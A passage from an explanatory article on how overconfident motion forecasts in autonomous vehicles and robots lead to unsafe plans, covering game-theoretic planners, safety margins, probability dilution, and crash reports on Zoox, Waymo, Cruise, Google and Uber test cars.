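| 4–6 seconds | 0.44 cm | 0.00 cm |

In the original network, 39% of the improvement came from the robot's later movements. The amounts are tiny, but they are averages over many scenes, and close interactions make up a small proportion of real traffic. Tang and colleagues did not test whether a planner using the network would have more collisions.

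The modified network receives the robot's path one step at a time, so later steps cannot affect earlier forecasts. Its position errors are about the same as the original's, but its likelihood score looks worse. Knowing the robot's path improved that score by 13.4% for the original network but only 4.8% for the modified one. Some of the lost improvement may have been legitimate, because the contribution of the first two seconds also fell. Still, a benchmark that ranks predictors by their fit to recordings will tend to favour those that use information people don't have. Tang and colleagues therefore propose requiring predictors to pass the Shapley test before anyone compares their accuracy.

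A predictor can pass the test and still be unsafe. Suppose the recorded drivers went first because the other driver waved them on, and the sensors did not record the wave. A predictor that works one step at a time would still learn that when a car pulls out in the first step, the other driver usually yields in the second. It would pass the test and still forecast a 90% chance of yielding. To correct this, designers would need to record the signals that drivers respond to, or collect data from cars whose decisions did not depend on those signals.

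### Driving as a game between leader and follower

Some designers instead calculate how other drivers will react from what those drivers want. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) first learn a human driver's preferences from examples of driving. They then calculate the human's best response to each plan the robot might follow, and the robot chooses the plan with the best outcome for itself, given that response. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a two-player game in which the robot leads and the human follows.

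The method lets the robot do things it would reject if it treated people as moving obstacles. In the lane-change example of Sadigh and colleagues, a robot using the moving-obstacle model merges behind the human's car, while the game-playing robot merges in front and relies on the human to brake. The game-playing robot also learns, without a hand-written rule, to back up slightly at a junction so that the human goes first. A user study suggests that real drivers respond as intended. A follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), added actions that test how a driver will respond, such as inching forward at a junction. These tests revealed drivers' preferences much better than passive observation did.

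The human may also expect to lead. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the noisy-rationality formula to forecast the human's behaviour in each role. A follower takes the robot's plan as given and chooses a response, while a leader chooses a path assuming that the robot will adapt to it.

Suppose a robot wants to merge in front of a human driver. For the human, keeping their place is worth 0, braking to let the robot in is worth −1, and a collision is worth −10. With β = 1, the forecast depends almost entirely on the role:

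- A follower treats the merge as certain and compares braking (−1) with a collision (−10). The chance that they keep going is about 1 in 8,100.
- A leader expects the robot to back off and compares keeping their place (0) with braking (−1). The chance that they keep going is 73%.

The driver has the same preferences and β in both cases. If the robot wrongly assumes the driver is a follower, it will merge with almost complete confidence while the driver is counting on the robot to wait. If the robot gave both roles equal probability, it would estimate a 37% chance that the driver keeps going.

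In Tian and colleagues' method, the robot estimates both the role and β from the human's recent movements and uses these estimates in a safety monitor. If neither role fits what the human is doing, the estimate of β falls and the forecast spreads out. However, the robot needs some time to observe the human, and it may have to commit to a merge before the driver's behaviour reveals the role.

Drivers can also change roles during an encounter. The planner in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) predicts how the robot's first few movements will affect the human's role, then forecasts the rest of the encounter with the new role. The robot can therefore try to persuade a leader to become a follower, but its plan then also depends on an assumption about how easily it can persuade people.

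The problem that Tang and colleagues identified remains even when the robot is right about the role. The formula for a follower assumes that the human responds to the robot's complete planned path, including movements it has not made yet. A simulated driver may therefore brake for a merge before a real driver could know about it. Frequent replanning limits the effect of this error, because the robot soon sees whether the human is braking.

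### Bayesian iterative best response

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, combine a neural predictor with a game in a planner called BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response). The predictor proposes five paths for each nearby car, with probabilities, and another program proposes up to 128 paths for the robot. The planner then goes through the cars in turn, starting with the robot. It raises the weight of paths that work well given the others' current weights and lowers the weight of paths that lead to conflicts:

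new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

It repeats this for ten rounds. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the confidence that the other driver is playing the game as modelled.

These updates can make an uncertain forecast nearly certain. Suppose the predictor gives another car a 70% chance of keeping its speed and a 30% chance of slowing to let the robot in, and the penalty for a conflict lowers the reward for keeping speed by 1.5 in each round. With c = 1, the probability of slowing rises to 66% after one round, and after ten rounds the chance of the car keeping its speed is less than one in a million. The planner observes nothing new about the driver between rounds, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the assumption that the driver will adapt to the robot. The researchers found that the distributions narrowed from round to round, and they present this as evidence that the method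 settles on a consistent outcome.

The confidence c is meant to keep this from going too far. As the robot drives, it compares each car's movements with two forecasts, the original and the one adjusted by the game. If the original fits better, c falls. With c = 0.1, ten rounds in the example would raise the probability of slowing only to 66%. In the researchers' tests, this mechanism improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on other scores. Because the robot compares only two forecasts, it can become confident in the better of two bad explanations, like the robot that knew only about goals A and B.

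BIBeR's performance dropped significantly when the robot updated last, so that it adapted to the other drivers. Much of BIBeR's advantage therefore depends on other drivers adapting to the robot.

How other cars respond in a test depends on how the simulator models them. The standard traffic in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, follows a simple rule for keeping a safe distance. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested with traffic controlled by a neural network called SMART. They consider SMART closer to human driving, and it also suits BIBeR's predictor better. The table shows overall scores out of 100 for 30 difficult lane-change scenarios. SPDM, the planner that supplies BIBeR's candidate paths, assumes that other cars will keep a constant velocity.

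| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR | 81.17 | 70.03 |
| BIBeR, with unsafe paths first removed using constant-velocity forecasts | 84.53 | 66.04 |

BIBeR scores worse than SPDM in rule-based traffic and about 10% better in learned traffic. Changing the traffic lowers SPDM's score by 21 points, three times BIBeR's gain over it. On more routine scenarios, BIBeR scores slightly below SPDM even in learned traffic. The lane-change result also depends on few events, since BIBeR's collision score in learned traffic is equivalent to one collision in 30 scenarios and SPDM's to two. BIBeR can exploit reactions when its predictor suits the simulated drivers, but these results cannot establish how real drivers would react.

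A good match may not always be necessary. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) presents a later planner that uses SMART as its predictor and inserts the robot's plan one step at a time, as Tang and colleagues recommend. The planner scored 89.07 on the same lane changes in the standard traffic, which SMART does not control. When the researchers hid the robot's plan from the predictor, the score fell by 4.36 points, mostly because the robot made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, hiding the plan made almost no difference.

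To save time, INTERACT predicts reactions to only five basic plans and then adjusts each plan without a new forecast. It assumes other drivers respond to the general intention, such as changing lanes, rather than to the exact path. A penalty keeps each adjusted plan close to the original. Without the penalty, the robot made more progress, but the share of scenarios in which it kept a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 percentage points on the broader set and 6.7 on the lane changes. The planner had moved away from the plan used for the forecast but was still using the same predicted reactions.

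## How an overconfident forecast becomes a collision

A planner uses its forecast to decide how much distance to keep from each person, so if the forecast is too narrow, the distance is too short. Searching through many plans adds to the error, because the plan that looks safest is often one whose risk the planner has underestimated. The robot collides with a person if it can no longer get out of the way by the time the person departs from the forecast.

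### Safety margins that are too short

Suppose a robot is about to pass a person on a pavement, and they will collide if the person strays towards the robot by more than the margin it leaves. The robot accepts a 1% risk of collision, and its predictor models the person's sideways position as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A normal variable exceeds its average by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the robot leaves a margin of 2.33 × 0.2, or about 0.47 metres. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 metres, that margin is only 0.93 standard deviations wide, and the person crosses it about 18% of the time.

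| True standard deviation | True risk with a 0.47 m margin | Margin needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 1% | 0.47 m |
| 0.25 m | 3% | 0.58 m |
| 0.30 m | 6% | 0.70 m |
| 0.50 m | 18% | 1.16 m |

The planner calculates a risk of 1% in every row. A robot that passes ten people at a true risk of 18% each has an 86% chance of at least one collision, compared with 10% if the forecast were right.

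A stricter limit helps less than a designer might expect. With a limit of 0.1%, the robot in the last row keeps 0.62 metres and its true risk is still 11%. With a limit of 0.01%, its true risk is 7%. To bring the true risk down to 1%, the designer would have to set the limit at about 3 in a billion.

Planners for cars use the same principle in two dimensions. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that keeps out of an ellipse around every other vehicle. The ellipse is sized to contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, then enlarged to allow for the size of both vehicles. Before it is enlarged, its width is proportional to the predicted standard deviation, so dividing the predicted variance by four halves that width.

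The researchers multiplied the variance of the forecasts by factors from a quarter to five and ran the planner in the nuPlan simulator. With a predictor called HAICU, cutting the variance to a quarter raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of a human expert's and lowered the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. But the overall score was best with the variance cut to a third, at 0.77 against 0.73 for the original forecasts, and the researchers conclude that HAICU's original forecasts were too wide. A narrow forecast is dangerous only if people's real behaviour varies more than the forecast allows. Widening the forecasts did not make the car safer either, since the time to collision was between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds at factors of two to five. The standard errors on these times are 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, so the differences may be chance.

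### Choosing the plan whose risk is most underestimated

A planner compares many plans using risk estimates that all contain some error, so it is more likely to choose a plan whose risk it has underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general, where the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated even if the estimates are right on average. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options have the same true value and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms, because a clearly better option is usually chosen despite the errors.

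The effect can lead a robot to accept a route that exceeds its limit on collision risk. Suppose every available route has a true risk of 3% and the limit is 1%, so the robot should reject them all. Its risk estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), so each route has a 16% chance of being estimated below the limit. If the planner considers 20 routes, there is a 97% chance that at least one estimate falls below the limit, and the lowest is typically about 0.4%. With 400 routes, the lowest is typically about 0.1%, which reflects a larger error because every route still has a true risk of 3%.

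This assumes that the errors are independent. An error that affects every route equally doesn't change which one the planner chooses, but it can still lead the robot to accept a route it should reject. Errors in real forecasts usually fall between these two cases, affecting some routes together but not others. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a person will leave by the door on the left, every route through the space on the right looks clear, and the planner steers the robot toward the space the person is about to enter.

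Many planners estimate risk by drawing sample futures from the forecast, which can make them overconfident even if the forecast is right. If a person steps into the robot's path in 5% of futures, 20 samples have a 36% chance of including none of those futures, in which case the planner calculates a risk of zero. In the experiments in *RAP* (2022), a planner with few samples underestimated the risk of collision and gave too much weight to staying on its intended path.

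Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, measured the optimiser's curse in simulated robots that plan with a learned model of what their own actions will do. The robots handled objects such as doors and blocks, so the evidence applies only indirectly to people. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the planner tried thousands of action sequences in the model and looked for the one whose predicted result was closest to an image of the goal. The sequence with the best prediction failed on 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68, the real result was further from the goal than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3.

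Counting only failures exaggerates the effect, since overrated plans are most likely to fail. A better test is to have the planner search more. Quadrupling the search improved the predicted result on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which may be chance. In a block-pushing task where the first model was more accurate, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96.

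The researchers also gave the planner only 30 recorded demonstrations to choose from in each of 168 new tasks. It solved 84 with one model and 87 with the other. Averaging the 30 demonstrations without using a model solved 127.

The curse also limits how much good calibration helps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of planning with learned models, points out that a predictor can be well calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for the plans that the planner selects. A test on recorded trajectories measures average calibration, but whether a robot collides depends on the plans it selects.

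### Losing the way out

A wrong forecast does no harm as long as the robot can still stop in time, but stopping in time quickly gets harder as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The table uses figures from *4.11 Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's guidance on road design, and adds the effect of braking half a second late.

| | 25 mph | 40 mph |
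|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 60 ft (18 m) | 154 ft (47 m) |
| Time to stop | 3.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Distance covered in half a second | 18 ft (5.6 m) | 29 ft (8.9 m) |
| Speed at the obstacle if the car brakes half a second late | 14 mph | 17 mph |

The last row is for a car that needed the whole braking distance to stop just short of the obstacle. The impact speeds are high because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the distance. The braking is gentle, at 11.2 feet per second squared, and about 90% of drivers brake harder. Braking twice as hard would halve the distances, but if the gap were also half as long, a half-second delay at 40 mph would lead to an impact at 25 mph.

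An overconfident forecast can use up a computer's advantage in reaction time over a human driver. Normal driver reaction times range from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, according to FHWA, the US highway agency, and a computer can react much faster. Suppose a predictor gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that a waiting car will pull out, and the planner brakes once the risk exceeds 1%. The car starts to move, and each tenth of a second of movement multiplies the odds that it is pulling out by four. The planner brakes only after five such observations, which take half a second. If the predictor had started at 1 in 200, the planner would have braked after the first observation.

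Stopping also does not always prevent a collision. A car that is halfway into another lane when its forecast fails may be just as exposed if it brakes, because its safety then depends on the other driver, whose behaviour it has already predicted wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a fault in Zoox's robotaxis in which an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph could leave the vehicle unable to avoid a collision.

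### A simulated robot with falsified uncertainty

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tested the effects of false confidence by falsifying the uncertainty estimates given to a planner. In the simulation, a small wheeled robot travels 36 metres along a 6-metre-wide corridor at up to 1 metre per second, while pedestrians walk along and across the corridor. The corridor has no landmarks, so the robot's estimate of its own position (its localisation) is also uncertain.

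Twenty times a second, the planner generates 400 variations on its current plan, each covering the next two seconds. It estimates the collision risk of each variation, penalises the risky ones and rejects any that exceed a fixed limit. It then averages the rest, giving more weight to the better ones. (The paper sets the limit at 5% in one formula and 95% in another. If the program used 95%, the penalty did nearly all the work.)

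The researchers made the uncertainty about the pedestrians either far too small or far too large, and did the same for localisation. They ran each of the four combinations at least 100 times. The table shows the results in the densest of three scenes.

| Pedestrian forecast | Localisation | Success rate | Travel time | Average predicted risk | Time steps within 0.8 m of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
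| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Inflated | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Inflated | Overconfident | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Inflated | Inflated | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

A run succeeds if the robot comes within 2 metres of its goal, even if it passed too close to people on the way. The other columns are averages over successful runs only. With the program's untuned default settings, the robot succeeded in 78.0% of runs, and those runs took 48.2 seconds on average.

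The paper counts a collision whenever the centres of the robot and a person are less than 0.8 metres apart. That is the sum of a 0.3-metre radius for the robot and a generous 0.5 metres for the person, so in reality many of these collisions would be near misses.

When both inputs were overconfident, the robot was inside the collision distance more than 50 times as often as predicted, even though the forecast was for the easiest case, the next twentieth of a second. The researchers scored the predictions with log loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that then happens. The predictions scored 1.04, where lower is better. Always predicting a 4.8% risk would have scored about 0.19.

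Overconfidence is probably only part of the explanation for the gap. The paper defines the planner's risk as the probability that a person's centre is inside a square 0.8 metres wide around the robot, but its test counts anyone inside a circle 1.6 metres wide, which has about three times the area. A person 0.7 metres away therefore counts as a collision, even though the planner would calculate almost no risk if it knew both positions exactly. This difference may be why the predicted risk was too low in all four settings, including those with inflated uncertainty.

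Comparisons between the settings avoid this problem because the geometry is the same in all of them. Making the pedestrian forecast overconfident lowered the success rate from 95% to 88% with overconfident localisation, and from 67% to 47% with inflated localisation. It had less effect on how close the robot came to people. With overconfident localisation, the share of time inside the collision distance rose from 4.1% to 4.8%, but trips were almost ten seconds shorter, so the time inside that distance stayed at about 2.3 seconds per trip.

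In the sparsest scene, overconfidence did little harm. The robot succeeded in 99.1% of runs with both inputs overconfident and in 98.0% with both inflated, and trips took 43 seconds either way. Inflating only the pedestrian uncertainty left the success rate at 99.1% but lengthened the trip to 58 seconds. When people are far apart, a planner can badly misjudge the risk and seldom meet a situation where the error matters.

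### Probability dilution

Inflating only the pedestrian uncertainty made the robot slow and hesitant, a mild form of the freezing described in the previous section. Inflating the localisation uncertainty as well cut the success rate in the densest scene from 95% to 67%, raised the average speed from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, and halved the predicted risk. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which a forecast is so spread out that it gives little probability to any one place, including where a collision would happen.

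Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain the effect for satellites that may collide. Two objects collide if their centres come within a distance R, the sum of their radii. If the best estimate is a direct hit, and the uncertainty about their relative position has a standard deviation of S in each direction, the calculated probability of collision is

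1 − exp(−R² ÷ 2S²)

No other estimate gives a higher probability for the same S. The table applies the formula to a robot whose path leads straight to a person's most likely position, with R = 0.8 metres.

| Standard deviation S | Calculated risk |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 99.97% |
| 0.8 m | 39% |
| 2 m | 7.7% |
| 2.8 m | 3.9% |
| 8 m | 0.5% |

With a limit of 5%, the robot rejects this path at a standard deviation of 2 metres and accepts it at 2.8 metres. Inflating two inputs can cause this change, because the variances of independent errors add. If the person's position and the robot's own position each have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the combined figure is 2.8 metres and the robot accepts the path, though it would have rejected it with either uncertainty alone.

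The margin calculation at the start of this section avoids this problem because it counts everything beyond the margin as a collision. In an open space, though, a person who strays far enough ends up past the robot. The collision region has a limited size, so a wide enough forecast puts most of its probability outside that region.

Satellite operators face this problem because they often know positions only to within hundreds of metres. Balch and colleagues cite a NASA group that treats a calculated collision probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the calculated probability stays below that threshold unless the uncertainty is less than about 170 metres, even if the objects are heading straight for each other.

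Whether the low collision probability is wrong depends on where the spread comes from. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite in random directions, a wider spread would make a collision less likely, but poor tracking data do not change where the satellite goes. Balch and colleagues conclude that a probability based on poor data is a misleading measure of risk. A Bayesian could reply that if the spread matches the real tracking errors, few such encounters end in a collision, so the low probability is right on average. That defence does not cover the robot in the corridor, because the researchers had inflated its uncertainty well beyond its real errors, which made its position forecasts underconfident and its collision forecasts overconfident.

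The inflation was also extreme. The researchers multiplied the variance of the pedestrian forecast by 1.2 at every step. If that compounds over all 40 steps, as their formula implies, the standard deviation grows 38-fold within two seconds, from 22 centimetres to more than 8 metres. The final standard deviation is wider than the corridor.

Dilution may not be the only cause of the failures. Inflating localisation uncertainty also cut the success rate from 88% to 47% when the pedestrian forecast was overconfident, so the harm did not require inflating both inputs. The researchers changed settings that control how widely the localisation program spreads its guesses, which may have made the robot's position estimate less accurate as well as less certain. But poor localisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the same settings did almost no harm in the sparsest scene.

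A planner can avoid dilution by keeping out of a region that grows with the uncertainty, as Shah and colleagues' planner does. Balch and colleagues show that a similar rule for satellites, based on whether their uncertainty regions overlap, keeps the risk below a chosen level. But with enough uncertainty, the regions fill the whole corridor and the robot freezes.

### When replanning comes too late

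Replanning helps because each new forecast starts from where the person is now, so earlier errors do not accumulate. Safety then depends on how far the forecast can go wrong in the time the robot needs to get out of the way. In the earlier example, a person walks at 1.3 metres per second when the predictor expects 1. A delivery robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared can stop in half a second. In that time the person gets only 15 centimetres ahead of the forecast, well within a margin of 0.47 metres. A car at 40 mph, braking gently, needs 5.2 seconds to stop, and by then the forecast is wrong by 1.6 metres.

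This may partly explain why overconfidence did so little harm in the sparsest corridor, where a slow robot replanned 20 times a second and had room to move aside. In a dense crowd, people block the robot's escape routes, and someone can walk into it even after it has stopped.

Replanning comes too late once the remaining distance is shorter than the braking distance plus the distance covered before the planner reacts. Wang and colleagues make the same point about safety monitors, which can raise a correct alarm too late for the backup plan to work. At 40 mph, the car that takes half a second to recognise that another car is pulling out travels 29 feet in that time and another 154 feet while braking, so it needs 183 feet to stop. If the other car starts to move when it is 200 feet away, the new plan stops the first car with 17 feet to spare. If the other car starts to move at 170 feet, the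 new plan is just as correct, but the first car hits the other at about 12 mph. Running the planner twice as often would make little difference, because most of the delay comes from waiting for enough evidence to overturn the forecast.

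## Robotaxi and test-car crashes traced to wrong predictions

Between 2016 and 2025, self-driving cars in the United States had at least six crashes after wrongly predicting what another road user would do. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Zoox blamed false confidence for a 2025 crash in Las Vegas. In the other cases, the companies or investigators reported only that a prediction was wrong, which is weaker evidence of overconfidence because even well-calibrated predictions are sometimes wrong.

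Most of the details come from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the road-safety regulator NHTSA when they decide that a product has a safety defect. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so a recall usually means a software update, often one already installed. The companies describe their own software in these reports, and none of the reports on these crashes includes the predictor's probabilities.

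### Zoox in Las Vegas

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was travelling at over 40 mph when a car approached its lane from a driveway. The software predicted that the car would keep going into the lane. As Shepardson reported for Reuters, the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, apparently to pass behind the car. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Nobody was injured.

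Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) contains the phrase "inaccurately confident prediction", quoted in the previous section, and does not mention any failure to detect the car. The prediction that the car would pull out made the space behind it look free. This error is unusual because expecting a car to pull out sounds cautious.

Suppose the predictor gave a 99.5% chance that the car would pull out. The planner would then calculate a 0.5% risk of collision for a route behind the car and accept the route if the limit were 1%. But if one in five cars that approach like this stops instead, the true risk is 20%.

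Zoox wrote in its recall report that the other car "incrementally encroaches" on the lane, but said on its website that the car was "quickly approaching", as quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. A car that creeps forward may well stop, so a near-certain prediction that it will pull out is hard to justify. The prediction was more reasonable if the car was moving fast.

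Zoox suspended all its driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it found through simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, where stopping takes longer, and it resumed service in areas with lower speeds. By April 17 it had updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles. The report does not describe the update, so it is unclear whether it made the predictor less confident in general or corrected its forecasts only for cars leaving driveways.

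### Two Waymo cars and one towed pickup

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards straight along the centre turn lane, with the pickup sticking out at an angle into the lane on the right. A Waymo car with no passengers came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused only minor damage.

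According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may incorrectly predict a towed vehicle's motion when the wheels on its rearmost axle are turned sharply to one side. Because the pickup was facing backwards, these were the wheels that steer, and they kept it from falling into line behind the tow truck. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch".

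Waymo does not say what path the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the truck, as a trailer does after a turn, and clear the lane. The report establishes that the prediction was inaccurate, but not how confident it was.

The second collision shows how a fleet can share one model's error. If one human driver in 100 would misjudge such a pickup, independently of other drivers, two particular drivers would both misjudge it only once in 10,000 times. But two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake if they approach from a similar position. Waymo had 444 vehicles with the faulty software. It began updating them nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12. Any car could have made the same mistake until it was updated, although Waymo judged such encounters exceptionally rare.

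Shared software also makes errors easier to correct, because the company can update every car. Human drivers may learn from hearing about an unusual crash, but nobody can make them all change how they drive.

### Cruise and the hidden front of a bus

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus entered the lane. Within a few seconds the bus slowed down, and the car braked too late and hit it from behind at about 10 mph.

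Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. Cruise adds in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car reacted to the front section's predicted movement rather than the rear section's actual movement.

The joint keeps the two sections at nearly the same speed, so if the rear is slowing, the front must be slowing too. The software predicted the rear's motion from the front's but did not use the rear's motion to correct its estimate of the front. A simpler model that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would probably have braked sooner.

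This was partly a tracking error, since the software was wrong about what the hidden section was doing at that moment as well as what it would do next. Cruise does not mention confidence in either account, but software that relies on a guess about something hidden rather than a measurement of something visible is acting as if the guess were nearly certain. The case that the software was overconfident is therefore stronger here than in the Waymo collisions.

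Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and removed it from its 300 vehicles two days afterward. Its cars met articulated buses every day, but ordinary encounters could not reveal the problem because the collision required both sections of the bus to be visible at first, the front to disappear from view, and the bus to slow within seconds.

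### Cruise's left turn

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An approaching car was travelling at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the Cruise car stopped in the intersection. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

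In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise argues that the other car's position in the right-turn lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and that its software chose the option with less potential for a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise also points out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

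The crash is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the choice to stop did not require much confidence in the forecast. Suppose the Cruise car would be hit from the front if it kept going and the other car turned right, or from the rear if it stopped and the other car went straight. If the front-end collision would be five times as bad, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a right turn is above one in six.

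The forecast of a right turn is harder to defend, because the car's high speed was evidence against it. Turning right with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 2.2 g, more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake hard first. The strength of this evidence depends on how far away the car was, which Cruise does not state. The predictor seems to have relied on the lane marking even though the driver was already breaking the speed limit.

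Cruise suspended these left turns and reduced the area where its cars operated. It updated the software on all 80 vehicles on July 6 and then gradually reintroduced the turns. The company concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. If so, the car had a better option than the two Cruise cited in its defence, and the crash involved a planning error as well as a prediction error.

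### Google's test car and the bus

On February 14, 2016, a Lexus test car operated by Google was preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) reports that the car detected sandbags around a storm drain in its way. It let several vehicles pass, then moved back towards the centre in front of an approaching bus. The software predicted that the bus would yield, but the bus kept going and the car hit the side of it. The car was moving at about 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph, and nobody was injured.

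The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop, according to Google's monthly report, quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Google self-driving car collides with bus*. The human backup therefore made the same wrong prediction as the software and had no reason to intervene until the bus failed to slow.

A bus travelling at 15 mph needs about 7 metres to stop under firm braking. If it has not started braking at that distance, it will cover the 7 metres in about one second. The car was moving at 2 mph and could have stopped almost immediately, but stopping would not have helped once it was in the bus's path.

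Google accepted some of the responsibility. It changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often, which suggests that the old forecasts had overestimated how often such vehicles yield in general. That is closer to evidence of miscalibration than a single wrong forecast, although Google did not report the size of the error.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel, was travelling at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data from the car to reconstruct what the software did.

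| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
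| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

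Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, the woman walked roughly 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her moving about 5 feet towards the car's path. The software repeatedly lost this evidence because it discarded her earlier positions. When her classification stayed the same long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the wrong goal, because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it.

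Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Crossing mid-block was missing from its list of goals, like destination C in the earlier example.

The NTSB does not report probabilities for the predicted paths, so its findings cannot directly show miscalibration. But the software made a definite forecast even for an object it could not identify, treating it as stationary and ignoring it unless it was directly in the car's path. The changing classifications were a sign that the object's identity was uncertain, and the planner made no allowance for that.

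Even a late correct prediction would probably have prevented the crash. The car could have stopped within its limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake if it had started braking a little more than two seconds before impact. But at 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted that the object it had classified as a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. Even after the delay, the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent a collision altogether. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. This was a planning failure, since the forecast was right by then. Braking at 1.2 seconds, with the faster build-up of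 braking force that Uber later allowed, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph, by a rough calculation.

Other protections also failed:

- The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.
- Uber had replaced teams of two operators with a single operator and rarely checked recordings of how operators behaved.
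- Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight, and noted that the woman was crossing where signs prohibited it. The wrong prediction was therefore only one cause of the crash, though it made the other protections necessary.

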